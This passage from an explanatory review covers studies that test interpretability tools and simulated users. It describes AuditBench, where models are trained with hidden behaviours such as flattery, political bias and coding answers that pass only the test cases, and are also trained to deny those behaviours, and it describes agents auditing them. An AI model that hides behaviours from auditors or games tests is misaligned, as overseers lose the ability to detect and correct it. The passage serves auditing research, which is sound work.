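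GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so a current model might detect implausibly low winter consumption in a household. A model may also accept its own narratives too readily. Each model also evaluated the other's narratives, and checks for favouritism did not change the main conclusions.

### AI agents that look for hidden behaviours

Researchers have applied the same comparison to interpretability tools, which people or AI agents use to learn what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. For example, a sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers can label with topics such as "criticism of government". An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

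*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools help an AI agent find a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. The researchers trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. Another language model checked whether any guess was right.

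In the baseline condition, the agent could only chat with the model, and it found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. In the other conditions it also had one type of extra tool. The three most successful didn't examine the model's internal activity at all:

- **Text completion (58.0%)** made the model continue a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format.
- **User sampling (53.2%)** made the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
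- **Prefilling (51.6%)** forced the model to begin its answer with certain words.

In all three, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without this second model, the same techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The techniques helped only in combination with the second model, so a study that compared only the assisted versions with chat might have credited the techniques alone.

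The five tools that read or altered the model's internal activity gave mixed results, depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change from the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| From example conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
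| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Explanations of a model's internal activity helped in some cases, though this is not visible in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this out in one of 16 investigations with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. But it also found this out in 15 with assisted text completion, which does not explain internal activity, so a company choosing a tool would have had no reason to prefer the explanations.

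The agent also failed to use some of the information it received. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and expect that it may narrow as agents improve.

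### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Interpretability tools may find planted behaviours unusually easily, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces in its internal activity. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the tools on odd behaviours that arose naturally, mostly in response to prompts from real conversations.

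The researchers first edited the prompt to establish what caused each behaviour. For instance, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 when the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second AI then saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It did this either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in free text.

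Each score below is the chance that the AI assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| AI making the predictions | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
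| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three AIs, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The study covered 1,294 proposed edits and several variations in how the AI used the tools, so this is good evidence that the tools add little on this task.

The tools did change individual answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that didn't, so its overall score barely changed.

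In one example, when asked about streamers' goals, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Given the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, the predicting AI wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had noticed that the name also appeared in the unrelated tool's default setting.

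Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the tools help more with planted behaviours. If a model secretly favours one country, that country's name may show up in its internal activity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the predicting AI can already read it. The predicting AI still has to identify which part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and the autoencoder's descriptions stated this for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

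The researchers also added a missing baseline to four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had led to the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The autoencoder may have helped to confirm these causes, but it wasn't needed to think of them.

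Predicting the effect of an edit is a proxy task, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. The tools would be more valuable for questions nobody can check this way, such as whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Poor results on the proxy task are a reason to doubt the tools on those questions too, but they aren't conclusive.

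### Using information that is already there

A simulated user's score can also be compared with an ideal reasoner's, using Guo, Ustun and Hullman's decision-theoretic framework. Guo and colleagues did this for a task in which the language model Qwen3-14B, playing the user, had to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. Qwen3-14B saw a comment and between one and five of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder.

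Accuracy was the same with one or two features as with none. It was higher than with none by 2 points with three features, 3 points with four and 4 points with five (95% confidence interval 3 to 5). The ideal reasoner, however, gained nothing from features after the third, so Qwen's later gains probably came from making better use of information it already had. Qwen still left most of that information unused, so training or a clearer display might help it more than extra features would.

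The researchers describe Qwen's answers as simulated human decisions, but they didn't test people on this task. The unused information therefore shows how much room Qwen had to improve, and a human auditor might have had more room or less.

### How well simulated users match people

The few direct comparisons with human results are not very encouraging. Hong and Roth had volunteers guess GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations, and gave the same kind of task to two language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, but by only 2 points for people. The comparison is imperfect because people saw a smaller set of questions and only GPT-4's explanations. The language models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from declining less often when they saw explanations. On the questions people answered,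 the simulated and human guesses matched about 60% of the time, compared with about half for random yes/no guesses.

Shu and colleagues' experiment on spotting AI-written posts supports the same conclusion, since a language model simulating a participant did far better than people given the same hints.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. It repeated a 2023 human experiment with seven language models as participants. The experiment compared causal and counterfactual explanations of predictions in a familiar setting (drink-driving limits) and an unfamiliar one (chemical safety). The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. They did best when predicting the AI's output and worst when rating their own confidence.

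*ConSim* (2025), which used language models to test concept-based explanations, cites this work as evidence that simulated and human conclusions tend to agree. But the cited work covers only one experiment, which may have been in the language models' training data. More importantly, every participant in that experiment saw explanations, so the comparison can't show whether language models reproduce the difference between having an explanation and having none.

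Gröner and Chiou (2026) studied a different task in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* and found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers also depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the character the model is told to play. Running a simulation thousands of times gives a more precise estimate of what that simulation produces, but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the result for people.

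A large gain with simulated users is still evidence that an explanation contains information relevant to the task, but it can't show that people will notice or believe that information. Spillner and colleagues found that people often barely look at an explanation, but a language model processes every word it receives. People may also be persuaded by parts of an explanation that a program would ignore.

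Simulations can also miss benefits. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, highlighted paths saved people effort in solving mazes, but a program that could solve any maze instantly would gain nothing from them.

Researchers can find out how far to trust a simulation by giving it and people the same cases, with and without the explanation, and comparing how much the explanation changes the results of each. A simulation that gets the same overall score as people may still respond to explanations differently. Agreement on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another, so researchers would need to repeat the check when they change the task or the type of explanation.

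This check is unnecessary when an AI agent is the intended user. A company that plans to have an agent audit its models can learn directly from experiments like AuditBench if it tests the agent it will use on behaviours like those it hopes to find. If human auditors will use the tools, the company still needs to test the tools with them.
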